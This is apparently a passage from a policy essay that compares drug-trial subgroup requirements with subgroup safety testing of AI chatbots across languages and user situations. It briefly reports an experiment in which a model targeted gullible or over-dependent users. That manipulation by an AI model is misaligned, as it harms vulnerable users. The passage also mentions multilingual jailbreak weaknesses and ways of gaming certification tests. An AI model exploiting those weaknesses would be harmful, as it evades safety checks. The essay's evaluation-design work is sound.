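In *BiDil for heart failure in black patients* (2007), the FDA defended its approval of BiDil by arguing that a trial to find which white patients might benefit would have taken years and many thousands of participants. Nobody had a plausible idea of who those patients were. Meanwhile, Black patients would have gone without a drug that appeared to cut their deaths by 43% (95% confidence interval 11% to 63%). This is a strong argument for approving BiDil promptly, but it isn't evidence that race explains how the drug works.

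Researchers have not identified a genetic marker that explains BiDil's effect. Veeva's *Genomic Response Analysis of Heart Failure Therapy in African Americans*, a registered study, was designed to test whether the benefit is greater in people with a gene variant that about half of Black patients carry. If so, approval by race would include many people who benefit less and exclude white patients with the same variant. Steimle and Schües report that the Heart Failure Society of America now recommends BiDil's two drugs, regardless of race, for patients who still have symptoms on the best standard treatment.

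The size of the benefit with modern treatment is also uncertain. HCPLive (2026) reports that a new trial of the two drugs missed its main goal, but an analysis combining several trials found lower mortality.

### Abacavir: testing for the cause

Doctors could test directly for the cause of allergic reactions to the HIV drug abacavir. Before screening, 5 to 8% of patients developed a suspected reaction in their first six weeks on the drug, and restarting it afterward could be fatal. In 2002, two research groups linked the reaction to a variant of an immune-system gene.

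Mallal, Phillips and colleagues (2008), in *HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir*, randomly assigned 1,956 patients to two groups. In one, doctors tested for the variant first and withheld abacavir from carriers. In the other, patients started the drug without waiting for a test. Fever and rash have many causes, so the researchers used a skin test to confirm suspected reactions. They confirmed none among 802 patients in the screened group and 23 among 842 (2.7%) in the unscreened group.

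All 23 patients with confirmed reactions carried the variant, and 22 of them were white. The results for the unscreened group show how much better it is to exclude people by cause than by race:

| Who would not get abacavir | Confirmed reactions avoided | People without a confirmed reaction denied the drug |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 22 of 23 | 691 |
| Carriers of the variant | 23 of 23 | 25 |

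The gene test predicts reactions imperfectly, since about half of the carriers had no confirmed reaction, but it can identify people at risk whom a warning addressed only to white patients would miss. NEJM Clinician describes a study of patients whose doctors had already diagnosed a reaction. Skin tests confirmed it in 42 of 130 white patients and 5 of 69 Black patients, and all 47 carried the variant.

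The FDA added the gene to abacavir's label in July 2008, according to NATAP's *FDA Approves Updated Labeling for ZIAGEN* (2008). The current warning, in the University of Washington's *Boxed Warning*, tells doctors to screen all patients and not to give abacavir to carriers. It also reports reactions in people without the variant, so doctors still need to watch for symptoms.

### What plays the part of the gene in AI?

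The amount of training text in each language explains only some of the differences between languages. It explains why many prompts were unusually hard in Javanese and Swahili, but not why open-weight models did badly on jailbreaking in Japanese and Korean, or why Grok did worse in English than in Bengali.

Whether safety training covered the language may matter more. Sarvam-M did poorly in five languages its developer had not prepared it for, and Oppong and colleagues found weak refusal signals in African languages. Both findings would fit this explanation.

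A developer could test this explanation with a randomized experiment, which doctors can't do with a gene. The developer could take 20 languages with similar amounts of training text, add safety examples in ten chosen at random, and compare the failure rates before and after. If the rates fell only in those ten, missing safety training would be a cause, and a certifier could ask for the list of languages covered by safety training. If they fell in all 20, the list would be a poor guide to where the system fails.

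Script is another candidate for defining groups, and it is easier to check. Hindi speakers often type in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, so a tester can run the same Hindi sentences in both. A large gap in safety results between the two would show that "Hindi" is too broad a group.

When a user's situation makes an answer dangerous, testers should group users by that situation, because age and income are only rough guides to who is in it. Even "people with diabetes" is too broad a group for fasting advice, because the risk of dangerously low blood sugar falls mainly on those who take insulin or certain other drugs. A tester who knows this can write cases about those drugs instead of covering every combination of age, income and illness.

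The causes of failure may also differ between models, because developers train them differently. A certifier who learns why one chatbot fails in Khmer has to check whether the explanation holds for the next chatbot, whereas the genetic variant that predicts an abacavir reaction is the same in every hospital.

### Searching the results for groups that fail

When nobody knows what causes the errors, software can look for groups with unusually high error rates. The main danger is that searching many groups will turn up coincidences, like the star-sign result in the ISIS-2 trial.

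Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a search with two safeguards. The tester first lists yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long, and splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, the software compares the error rates of discovery questions with and without it. The software then repeats the comparison many times with the yes-or-no labels randomly shuffled, to see how large a difference chance can produce. It tests properties with larger differences on the holdout set, and reports a property only if the difference there is in the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

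The researchers tried this on 160 questions in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables. The model got 65% of the questions wrong when finding a code took three lookups, but 7.5% when it took one. The search found this pattern easily. It confirmed no differences on samples from two public tests, but the samples were too small for that to be reassuring. In simulations of similar size, the method confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to reach about 36 to 47 points before the method found it 80% of the time.

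Groups with high rates of safety failures are harder to identify because these failures are rarer than ordinary errors. A test with 10,000 prompts and a failure rate of 0.2% has only 20 failures. If a tester divides the prompts into 100 equal groups, about two groups will have two or more failures by chance alone, giving them failure rates at least ten times the average.

Other methods don't need a list of properties. *AIA²* (2026) groups examples by both their meaning and the model's output, so similar examples with similar mistakes end up together. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), software chooses which mistakes to show a person, who says whether they belong to the same group. In tests on toxic comments, the best versions of this method recovered several known groups fairly accurately using 2–10% of the available labels.

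A certifier should treat the results of these searches as leads that still need testing. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which suggest where a problem might be, from confirmatory ones, which test a stated hypothesis and are most practical for a small number of groups. A search can narrow thousands of groups to five, and the tester can then write enough new prompts to test those five.

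### Multicalibration

Multicalibration makes predictions reliable in many overlapping groups at once. It applies to software that gives each case a probability, such as a 1% chance that a chatbot's answer is unsafe. The predictions are calibrated if about 1% of the answers with a score of 1% really are unsafe, about 5% of those with a score of 5%, and so on. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, require this to hold within every group in a chosen collection, not just on average:

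| v − failure rate among members of S with score v | ≤ α

Here S is any group in the collection, v is any score, and α is the largest error the tester will accept.

Suppose the software gives each of 10,000 answers a 1% chance of being unsafe, and 100 of them are unsafe. The
score is right on average. But if 500 of the answers are in Swahili and 50 of those are unsafe, the true rate is 10% in Swahili and about 0.5% in the other languages. The method finds a group and score for which the predicted and true rates differ by more than α, moves those predictions towards the true rate, and repeats until no such gap remains. Here it would raise the Swahili scores to about 10% and lower the others.

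The number of labelled examples the method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 1,024 groups to 59,049 adds much less work than testing each group separately would. But the number of examples rises steeply as the smallest group shrinks, so the method doesn't solve the shortage of cases from rare groups.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of multicalibration that runs in hundreds of Meta's models and doesn't require engineers to list the groups, which they often struggle to do. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to predicting false statements and safety violations by language models, with groups such as medical questions.

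A certifier can learn from accurate predictions that a chatbot's Swahili answers fail 10% of the time. To make the chatbot safer, the developer still has to fix the model or send the risky answers to a person.

### When nobody recorded the trait

Neither searching nor multicalibration can separate people whom the data don't distinguish. Suppose 1,000 users ask the same question about fasting, and the answer is dangerous for 20 of the 100 who take insulin and for nobody else. If no record mentions insulin, a predicted risk of 2% for everyone is correct on average and can be correct in every recorded group, even though the true risk for insulin users is 20%.

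A recorded trait may partly reflect an unrecorded one that puts users at risk. If older users are more likely to take insulin, comparing results by age will show a difference, much as age partly stood in for past infection in the Dengvaxia trials. The tester might then put an age limit on the advice and leave younger insulin users unprotected.

The only real remedy is to collect the missing information. Mahamadou and colleagues recommend that hospitals record patients' housing stability, interpreter use and preferred language for discharge instructions. An AI tester can write the missing trait into invented cases, but has to think of it first. Interviews like those at Stanford can help, because a nurse who works with dialysis patients knows things that the existing records don't show.

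### When unequal results mislead

Even an accurate comparison between recorded groups can lead to the wrong conclusion about the model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible model will often have different error rates in different groups, because some groups have more cases that are hard for any model.

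Suppose a chatbot has to guess from a message whether the writer is a child. Some messages make this clear, and a good model gets all of them right. Others are ambiguous, and no model can get more than 80% of those right.

| Group | Share of messages that are ambiguous | Lowest possible error rate | Chatbot's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 2% |

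The chatbot makes five times as many errors for group B as for group A, but no model given the same messages could do better for either group. Its error rates for A and C are equal, but every error for C is avoidable. Someone who looked only for unequal results would blame the developer for B's errors and overlook C's.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest also comparing each group with a sample of the whole population, weighted to have the same mix of cases. In the example, this would mean comparing C's clear messages with everyone's clear messages, which would reveal the problem. But the adjustment can also hide a fault that the developer could fix. If better training could have cut errors on ambiguous messages from 20% to 5%, group B would be experiencing avoidable errors, but the weighted comparison would still attribute the whole gap to B's harder messages.

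The groups' data may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the people. Barocas and colleagues mention a US government test in which face-recognition software more often failed to match two photographs of the same person when that person was Asian. The testers noted that the gap might come from differences in the time between the two photographs.

These are reasons to be careful about calling a model unfair, but they don't show that it meets a safety limit. If the limit is 5%, the chatbot is not safe enough for group B, even if no developer could do better. If the errors are unavoidable, more training won't help, and the chatbot should ask for proof of age or treat unclear cases as children.

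### Whether naming a group can harm it

Testing a group separately and publishing the result can stigmatise its members. Steimle and Schües argue that when researchers report results by race, people tend to read the differences as biological, even when poverty, discrimination or worse medical care caused them. Their example is a heart failure score that added three points for risk of death if a patient was not Black. Black patients therefore looked less likely to die than otherwise identical patients, and doctors were less likely to refer them to a specialist.

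Some of BiDil's supporters shared part of this concern. DailyNurse's *BiDil Controversy Continues as FDA Approves First Race-Specific Drug* reports that the Association of Black Cardiologists and other groups endorsed the approval but worried that calling BiDil a drug for Black people could keep it from others who would benefit.

In AI testing, Barocas and colleagues warn that inferring people's race or gender from their appearance can be inaccurate and demeaning. A dataset that records who belongs to a group can also endanger those people, who may not want the evaluation done, whatever its benefits.

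Supporters of subgroup testing reply that leaving a group out does not protect it from a bad product. BiDil's defenders accepted race as a substitute until researchers found a better marker, because patients were dying in the meantime. A chatbot that handles psychosis badly will continue to do so even if no one publishes a separate result for users with psychosis.

A certifier can reduce the stigma without dropping the test. It can report that "the model often endorses delusions", which describes a fault in the product, rather than that "people with psychosis are high-risk users", which makes the users sound like the problem. Testers can often use invented users instead of labelling real ones, and they can ask members of the group which questions to include and how to report the results. The objection remains serious when a developer would have to infer a sensitive trait from real people's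 conversations. In that case, the certifier should look for a test that doesn't need that information.

### When to stop adding groups

A practical list would start with groups for which there is an explainable reason the system might fail and for which failure could cause serious harm. For a health chatbot, these might include insulin users, people with delusions and speakers of languages not covered in safety training. The list would also include protected categories where the law requires them or where past discrimination gives reason to expect the system to behave differently. The certifier would add groups found through searches or monitoring after release, and remove broad categories once testers identified the underlying cause of the failures.

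This still leaves groups that nobody has a reason to suspect. A certifier can't test them all, but can draw some at random. If 59 languages drawn at random from a list all meet the limit, the certifier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the languages on the list exceed it. At 3,000 prompts each, that takes 177,000 prompts, compared with 21 million to test every language on a list of 7,000. Up to about 350 of the 7,000 could still be unsafe, so the certifier would have to decide whether to accept that or limit approval to languages with their own results.

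## Would a requirement change what is tested?

Once a certifier has chosen its groups, it still has to get developers to test them properly. The US has tried to do something similar with its drug rules for more than thirty years. Those rules have worked best when money depended on delivering the evidence, and worst when a company could sell its drug before studying a group.

### Who takes part in drug trials now

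The clearest improvement is in the enrolment of women. GAO's *Women Sufficiently Represented in New Drug Testing* (2001) reviewed 36 drug applications and found that women made up more than half of the participants in the larger, later trials, but only 22% in the small early trials that set the doses, where a problem like zolpidem's might first show up. *Advocating for collaboration among key partners to promote diversity in clinical studies* puts women's average share at 51% in the trials behind FDA approvals from 2014 to 2019. In trials for cancer and for heart, blood, kidney and hormone disorders, their share has stayed at about 40%.

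Most participants in publicly funded research are now women. NIH (2026) reports that 57.8% of the 11 million participants in its 2025 studies were female and 35.3% male, with the rest unknown. But that figure pools all the studies. GAO's *National Institutes of Health* (2015) pointed out that a similar majority in 2014 could hide a shortage of women in studies of particular diseases, such as heart disease, and that the NIH did not routinely check for this. The NIH has since published enrolment by disease.

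Enrolment by race and ethnicity has improved much less. *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs* (Zaaijer and Groen, 2025) compared the participants in 341 pivotal trials, which supported approvals from 2017 to 2023, with the US population. A trial counted as representing a group unless the group's share of participants was significantly below its share of the population. Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people were all represented in only 20 trials (6%). Among the trials for drugs approved in 2023, 23% represented Black people and 30% represented Hispanic people. Representation of Black people had fallen since 2019.

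The 6% figure is a rough measure because a significance test can make a small trial look more representative than a large one. Black people are 13.7% of the US population. Three Black patients in a trial of 50 would not be significantly below that share, but 600 in a trial of 5,000 would be. The FDA didn't report the size of each trial until 2022, which makes the earlier results harder to interpret. Even a trial that matches the population may include too few people from a small group to reveal a difference.

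The share of Black participants depended heavily on where companies ran their trials. In trials held entirely in the United States, Black people made up 17.7% of participants on average, above their share of the population. But the median share of participants at US sites fell from 47% for drugs approved in 2020 to 25% for those approved in 2023. Companies generally run one worldwide trial and submit it to several regulators. A company that moves its trial to China or Western Europe will usually enrol fewer Black patients, even if each clinic recruits fairly.

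Enrolment of women may have risen more easily because every clinic has women among its patients, so researchers could enrol many more of them by no longer turning them away. To enrol more Black or Hispanic patients, a company may have to open clinics in different places, and US law set no racial enrolment targets that would have forced it to. The FDA had published the make-up of these trials since 2015, so publicity alone was evidently not enough to make companies do this.

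### What became of the duty to analyse

The NIH Revitalization Act of 1993 requires publicly funded trials to allow a "valid analysis" of differences by sex and race, but for more than twenty years nobody could say how often researchers complied. The Government Accountability Office found in 2015 that the NIH relied on individual staff to check, had no set place where they were required to record their findings, and kept no summary figures. The NIH added questions to its staff's checklist in 2016 and published data in 2021 on researchers' plans to analyse results by sex.

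Checks on enrolment plans were also weak. *Plans and Enrollment Often Fell Short for Underrepresented Groups* (2024), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined a sample of NIH-funded trials. One-third did not plan to include all racial and ethnic groups, and most of the completed trials missed their targets for underrepresented groups. BioWorld's *Many NIH-funded trials missing the mark on inclusion* adds that 57% of the plans gave no reason for their targets, and describes inclusion as a "check-the-box exercise" for many researchers.

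A separate NIH policy from 2016 directs researchers to take sex into account when designing, analysing and reporting studies. *Fewer than half of NIH-funded studies analyze sex differences* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a review of 574 studies published under that policy. Although 61% of the studies included both sexes, only 44% analysed results by sex.

Requiring more analysis doesn't necessarily produce better evidence. Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, examined 200 recent studies whose titles claimed that an effect depended on sex or gender. Fewer than a quarter presented statistical evidence consistent with the claim. A certifier who requires comparisons between every pair of groups, without specifying how to make them, could get similarly unsupported claims of group differences.

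Compulsory public reporting had a more visible effect. According to the Milken Institute, 14.4% of completed trials reported their participants' ethnicity in the three years before new federal reporting rules, and 23.9% did in the three years afterwards. Reporting increased much faster among trials funded by the NIH, which had its own reporting requirement. *Reporting and Representation of Participant Race and Ethnicity* also found high rates of reporting in 363 NIH-funded trials in children. Children from racial and ethnic minorities made up a larger share of the participants in those trials than of the US population. Researchers who depend on the NIH for grants have a reason to comply that drug companies lack.

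### Testing drugs in children

Congress used both a requirement and a reward to get drugs tested in children. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 requires companies to do the testing, but the FDA often defers it until after approval. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) followed the studies still outstanding when the FDA approved new drugs between 2011 and 2023. Of the studies due by the end of 2024, companies completed only 24.3% on time. They received extensions for more than half, averaging 2.9 years.

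| Ten years after a drug's approval | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Required studies completed | 92.0% | 59.5% |
| Drugs with all studies completed (expected) or with any resulting change to the label (actual) | 90.4% | 52.8% |

Drug labels took an average of 8.3 years to change when the studies showed a lack of safety or benefit in children, compared with 5.7 years when they supported use. Doctors could prescribe the drugs to children in the meantime.

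The FDA had little power to speed up late pediatric studies. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) covers 137 required studies of drugs approved from 2015 to 2019, of which 65 ran late. The agency sent non-compliance letters for nine studies. Companies later completed two of them, and the other seven were still late a median of about four years after the letter. The FDA could fine companies for neglecting required studies in adults, but the law barred it from doing so for studies in children.

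Congress has since tried to close this gap. President Trump signed the Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act in February 2026 (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, *President Trump Signs McCaul's Give Kids A Chance Act Into Law*, 2026). One section of the bill strengthens the FDA's power to act against companies that don't finish their paediatric studies, according to *One Pager of the Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act* by Kids v Cancer, which campaigned for the bill. It is too early to know whether more companies will finish their studies.

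The reward is six extra months of protection from competitors. *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA* counts more than 300 studies and 148 label changes under this programme between 1998 and May 2008. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* reports that 254 drugs received the extra months between 2002 and 2023.

The reward works because a company doesn't receive it until it delivers the studies. When a study is due after approval, the company can already sell the drug, so the regulator can no longer withhold approval until the study is done. To enforce the requirement, the regulator would have to be willing to take the drug away from adults who need it.

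The reward was expensive, though. *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants* cites a 2018 analysis by Sinha and colleagues, which found that trials cost a median of $36.4 million per drug, while the median net return was $176 million for the 48 drugs with financial data. Patients and insurers paid for that return through six more months of high prices. The reward is also worth most for drugs that sell well to adults, which may not be the drugs children most need tested.

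It is hard to divide the credit between the two laws. A company can earn the extra months with a study it already had to do, as *Policy strategies for inclusion of pregnant and lactating women in vaccine research* explains. The FDA counts at least 1,000 paediatric labelling changes under the two laws and an earlier rule combined. *US FDA Plan To Limit Studies Eligible For Pediatric Exclusivity Criticized* (Sutter, 2025) reports that drug companies and a rare-disease patients' group objected to an FDA plan to narrow the reward.

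### What AI law requires

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on subgroups, but they apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Article 10 requires developers to use training and test data that suit the people and setting the system is meant for. Article 13 requires the instructions to give the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Article 9 requires developers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

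These duties are closer to the FDA's 1998 rule on presenting data by sex, age and race than to a strict subgroup requirement. The Act sets no minimum number of cases for a group and no maximum failure rate. The phrase "when appropriate" also allows a developer to decide that a separate result is unnecessary, and for most high-risk uses the developer assesses its own compliance. The duties were due to apply from August 2026 but have been postponed to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

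A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet them. The code focuses on very large harms, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. It does not list languages or user groups that a developer must test separately.

One part of the AI Act does apply to chatbots. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that learned to encourage lonely teenagers to use drugs could fall under the ban, even if its developer never intended this. But in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model targeted users who were gullible or too dependent on it, and neither trait is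 on the Act's list.

In the United States, the FDA has come closest to such a requirement for medical devices that use AI. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that companies test these devices separately in groups defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity and similar traits. The draft is not binding, and past reporting was poor. Windecker and colleagues reviewed 903 authorised AI devices in 2025 and found reports of a clinical performance study for only 505. Of those studies, 28.7% gave data by sex and 23.2% covered age groups. Only about 16% of all the devices therefore had public data by sex.

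Researchers don't reliably report even the make-up of their samples. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* reviewed 90 NIH-funded studies of AI for eye care. Just under half reported participants' sex, and slightly fewer reported their race. The share reporting race rose from 11.1% in 2020 to 72.1% in 2021, then fell to 18.2% in 2022, so improvements can disappear quickly without enforcement.

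### What developers do voluntarily

In the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, developers recognised a need for tests in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its paper covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and tests for these risks are heavily concentrated in English.

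A Frontier Model Forum brief advises developers to report results by language and kind of harm instead of relying on one overall score. It also advises them to report dialect or script where it matters, to report how much the graders disagreed, and to check a model judge separately in each language before relying on it. The brief recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because a failure in Swahili could come from the model or from a filter the developer added around it, and the two need different repairs.

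These recommendations go well beyond what developers published in 2025. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave a single figure for multilingual safety, expressed as a change from an earlier model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 listed scores in more than a dozen languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but the scores were from a test of general knowledge. Neither card reported how often the model gave unsafe answers in Swahili.

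Since nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests three tiers of coverage. High-priority languages would get full testing, a second set basic testing, and low-resource languages a minimum safety check and some research funding. The Forum would choose the first tier by number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse the model, the variety of language families and scripts, and the available resources.

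The brief gives no numbers for the tiers, so a certifier would have to supply them. Suppose it chose these:

| Tier | Languages | Answers checked in each | Failure rate ruled out if none is unsafe (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20 | 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| Basic | 80 | 300 | Above 1% |
| Minimum | 400 | 30 | Above 10% |

The guarantee would be a hundred times weaker for speakers of a language in the lowest tier than for speakers of one in the top tier. The model would probably also be least safe for speakers of the lowest-tier languages. The certifier could describe the difference on a label, but should not call the model equally well tested in all 500 languages.

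Tiers based on ordinary use also do little against deliberate misuse. The Forum accepts that jailbreak tests need broader coverage, because an attacker can choose any language, mix several in one prompt, or write one language in another's script.

### Cost, delay and small markets

Either tiered or full testing would cost far less than a single pivotal drug trial, though developers can object that even tiered testing is expensive. At three minutes per answer, native speakers would need 4,800 hours to judge the 96,000 answers in the table's plan, which would cost $240,000 at $50 an hour. Giving all 500 languages the full test would take 75,000 hours and cost $3.75 million. Writing and translating the prompts would add to both figures.

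The comparison is less favourable if the developer has to repeat the tests for every update. With a new version every month, the tiered plan would cost about $2.9 million a year in judging alone. Tests for weapons and cyberattacks would cost more per answer, because the reviewer must know both the language and the relevant biology or software. For many languages, there may be no such reviewer.

A shortage of reviewers in a language would also delay every update for its speakers. Two reviewers, for example, would need nearly two working weeks to judge 3,000 answers. The certifier could let the developer keep the previous version running in that language until the new one passes. Speakers would lose little by waiting if the update mainly improved coding, but more if it fixed a dangerous fault.

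A developer might propose to release the system first and finish the tests afterwards. The paediatric studies show that work due after approval may not be done on time. A certifier that agrees to a delay should therefore decide in advance what happens if the deadline is missed. For example, approval for Swahili could end automatically on a fixed date unless the developer has submitted the results. The certifier could then enforce the deadline without starting a dispute, and the product could stay on sale in other languages.

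Another objection is that the developer might withdraw from small markets, so the people the rule is meant to protect would lose the product. Suppose a language has 20,000 users, each bringing in a profit of $1 a year. One full test a year, at $7,500 for judging, would still leave a profit. Monthly tests would cost $90,000 a year and cause a loss, so the developer would do better to drop the language.

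The threat is real for very small languages, but it depends on who pays for testing and how often. A government or a group of developers could pay for one set of prompts and reviewers and use them for every model. The Forum expects the need for such shared test facilities to grow, and sees government AI safety institutes as natural partners. The certifier could also require a full test only after changes that are likely to affect safety, and a short check after other changes.

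A reward could help where a requirement would drive developers away. A government might pay a fixed sum for each low-resource language in which a developer completes an approved test, or favour models tested this way when it buys AI for public services. It should pay only after the test is complete, just as drug companies get six extra months of market exclusivity only after they complete their trials. But a fixed sum would be better than one tied to a product's total sales. The drug companies' reward depends on sales, so a $36 million set of trials could earn a company several times its cost.

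A company can also withdraw a language in name only, by taking Swahili off its list of supported languages while the chatbot goes on answering in Swahili. Swahili-speaking users then face the same risks as before, but those risks are less likely to be measured. A certifier would need to count any language people actually use with the chatbot, whether or not it is on the list.

### Box-ticking

The inspector general's findings suggest that researchers can meet a requirement on paper without thinking much about the groups concerned. An AI developer could do the same more cheaply by machine-translating its English prompts and having a model grade the answers, with no one checking its grades. Even language slices as weak as some that Onuoha and colleagues audited would produce a failure rate for every language, but some of those rates would be meaningless.

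Asking for a plan would not prevent this, since many of the NIH-funded researchers had submitted plans without giving reasons for their targets. The certifier would have to specify what makes a result acceptable. For a language, that could include the number of different prompts, who checked the translation, and how often the judge made mistakes in that language. The certifier should be able to treat a result without this information as missing.

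Developers might also train their models on the listed languages and neglect the others. That training would make the models safer for speakers of the listed languages, but the test results would then be weaker evidence of safety in other languages. Sarvam-M did well in the Indian languages its developer had prepared it for and badly in Khmer and Lao.

To discourage this, the certifier could choose some of the languages at random after the developer has finished the model. A developer that doesn't know which languages will come up has a reason to improve the model in all of them. This method requires reviewers to be on call in many languages, and it works only if the prompts stay secret. The Forum warns that test questions can leak into training data through translations, which are harder to trace than the English originals, and recommends protecting test sets and renewing them regularly.

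A similar approach could work for user context. The certifier might publish the general rule that health answers must be safe for people with common illnesses, but keep secret which illnesses and invented users it tests. This would resemble real use, where developers can't know which users they will get, though they would object that they can't prepare for an unknown test.

### Who controls the tests

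A requirement could increase testing in Swahili without giving Swahili speakers any say over what counts as harm. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied this problem in twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa and in three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. For each, they asked who designed the evaluation and who controlled the computers, funding and access to models it depended on.

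In the joint multilingual test, Singapore ran the models in all ten languages on its own platform and developed the guide for annotators. Kenya's institute judged the Swahili answers and wrote the Swahili analysis. In the later test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers also created tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But other institutes set the scoring, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

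The division of work matters for the quality of the evidence. The model judges in the agent test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice the mistakes in Swahili, but they did not control the judges. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of work caused the errors.

Adan and colleagues rate only two of the twelve projects as giving African researchers a high degree of independence. One, a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, used about 20 hours of foundation-funded time on powerful processors. The other, a South African project, used its university's hardware and some rented computing. Neither needed the resources of a large AI company. Other teams relied on free credits from the companies whose models they were testing, or on several short-term sources at once, so they could not be sure they would be able to test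 the next version.

The rating is partly circular, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are too few for a statistical result, and public records may omit some of the smaller partners' work. Canada, a rich country, had much the same role as Kenya in the joint tests, so poverty can't fully explain who ran the models. Either country's institute may have chosen its role.

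None of the five African projects that measured models' abilities reported having access to a commercial model before its release, so their results could not affect the decision to release it. A certifier could change this by making approval for use in Swahili depend on a test that Swahili-speaking evaluators help design and can run themselves. Adan and colleagues recommend that each partner in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work, with the right to publish its findings. They also recommend that access last several years, so that evaluators can repeat a test when the model changes.

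Developers could reply that more evaluators with more rights would slow testing and make the results harder to compare. If Kenya and Singapore define fraud differently, a model may pass in one country and fail in the other, which may be correct when the laws or the dangers differ. A certifier could keep a common set of prompts for comparing languages, let each partner add its own set for local harms, and report results for each set separately.

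Independence is hardest to arrange for the most dangerous topics. The Forum notes that export-control laws may restrict who can see prompts about weapons, and that every extra translator adds another way for dangerous details to leak. A Kenyan biologist might therefore not be allowed to read a Swahili answer, even if she is the best person to judge it. The Forum suggests that government institutes provide secure facilities for such work, and that testers publish their methods and overall results but keep the prompts private. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has its own computers for this work.
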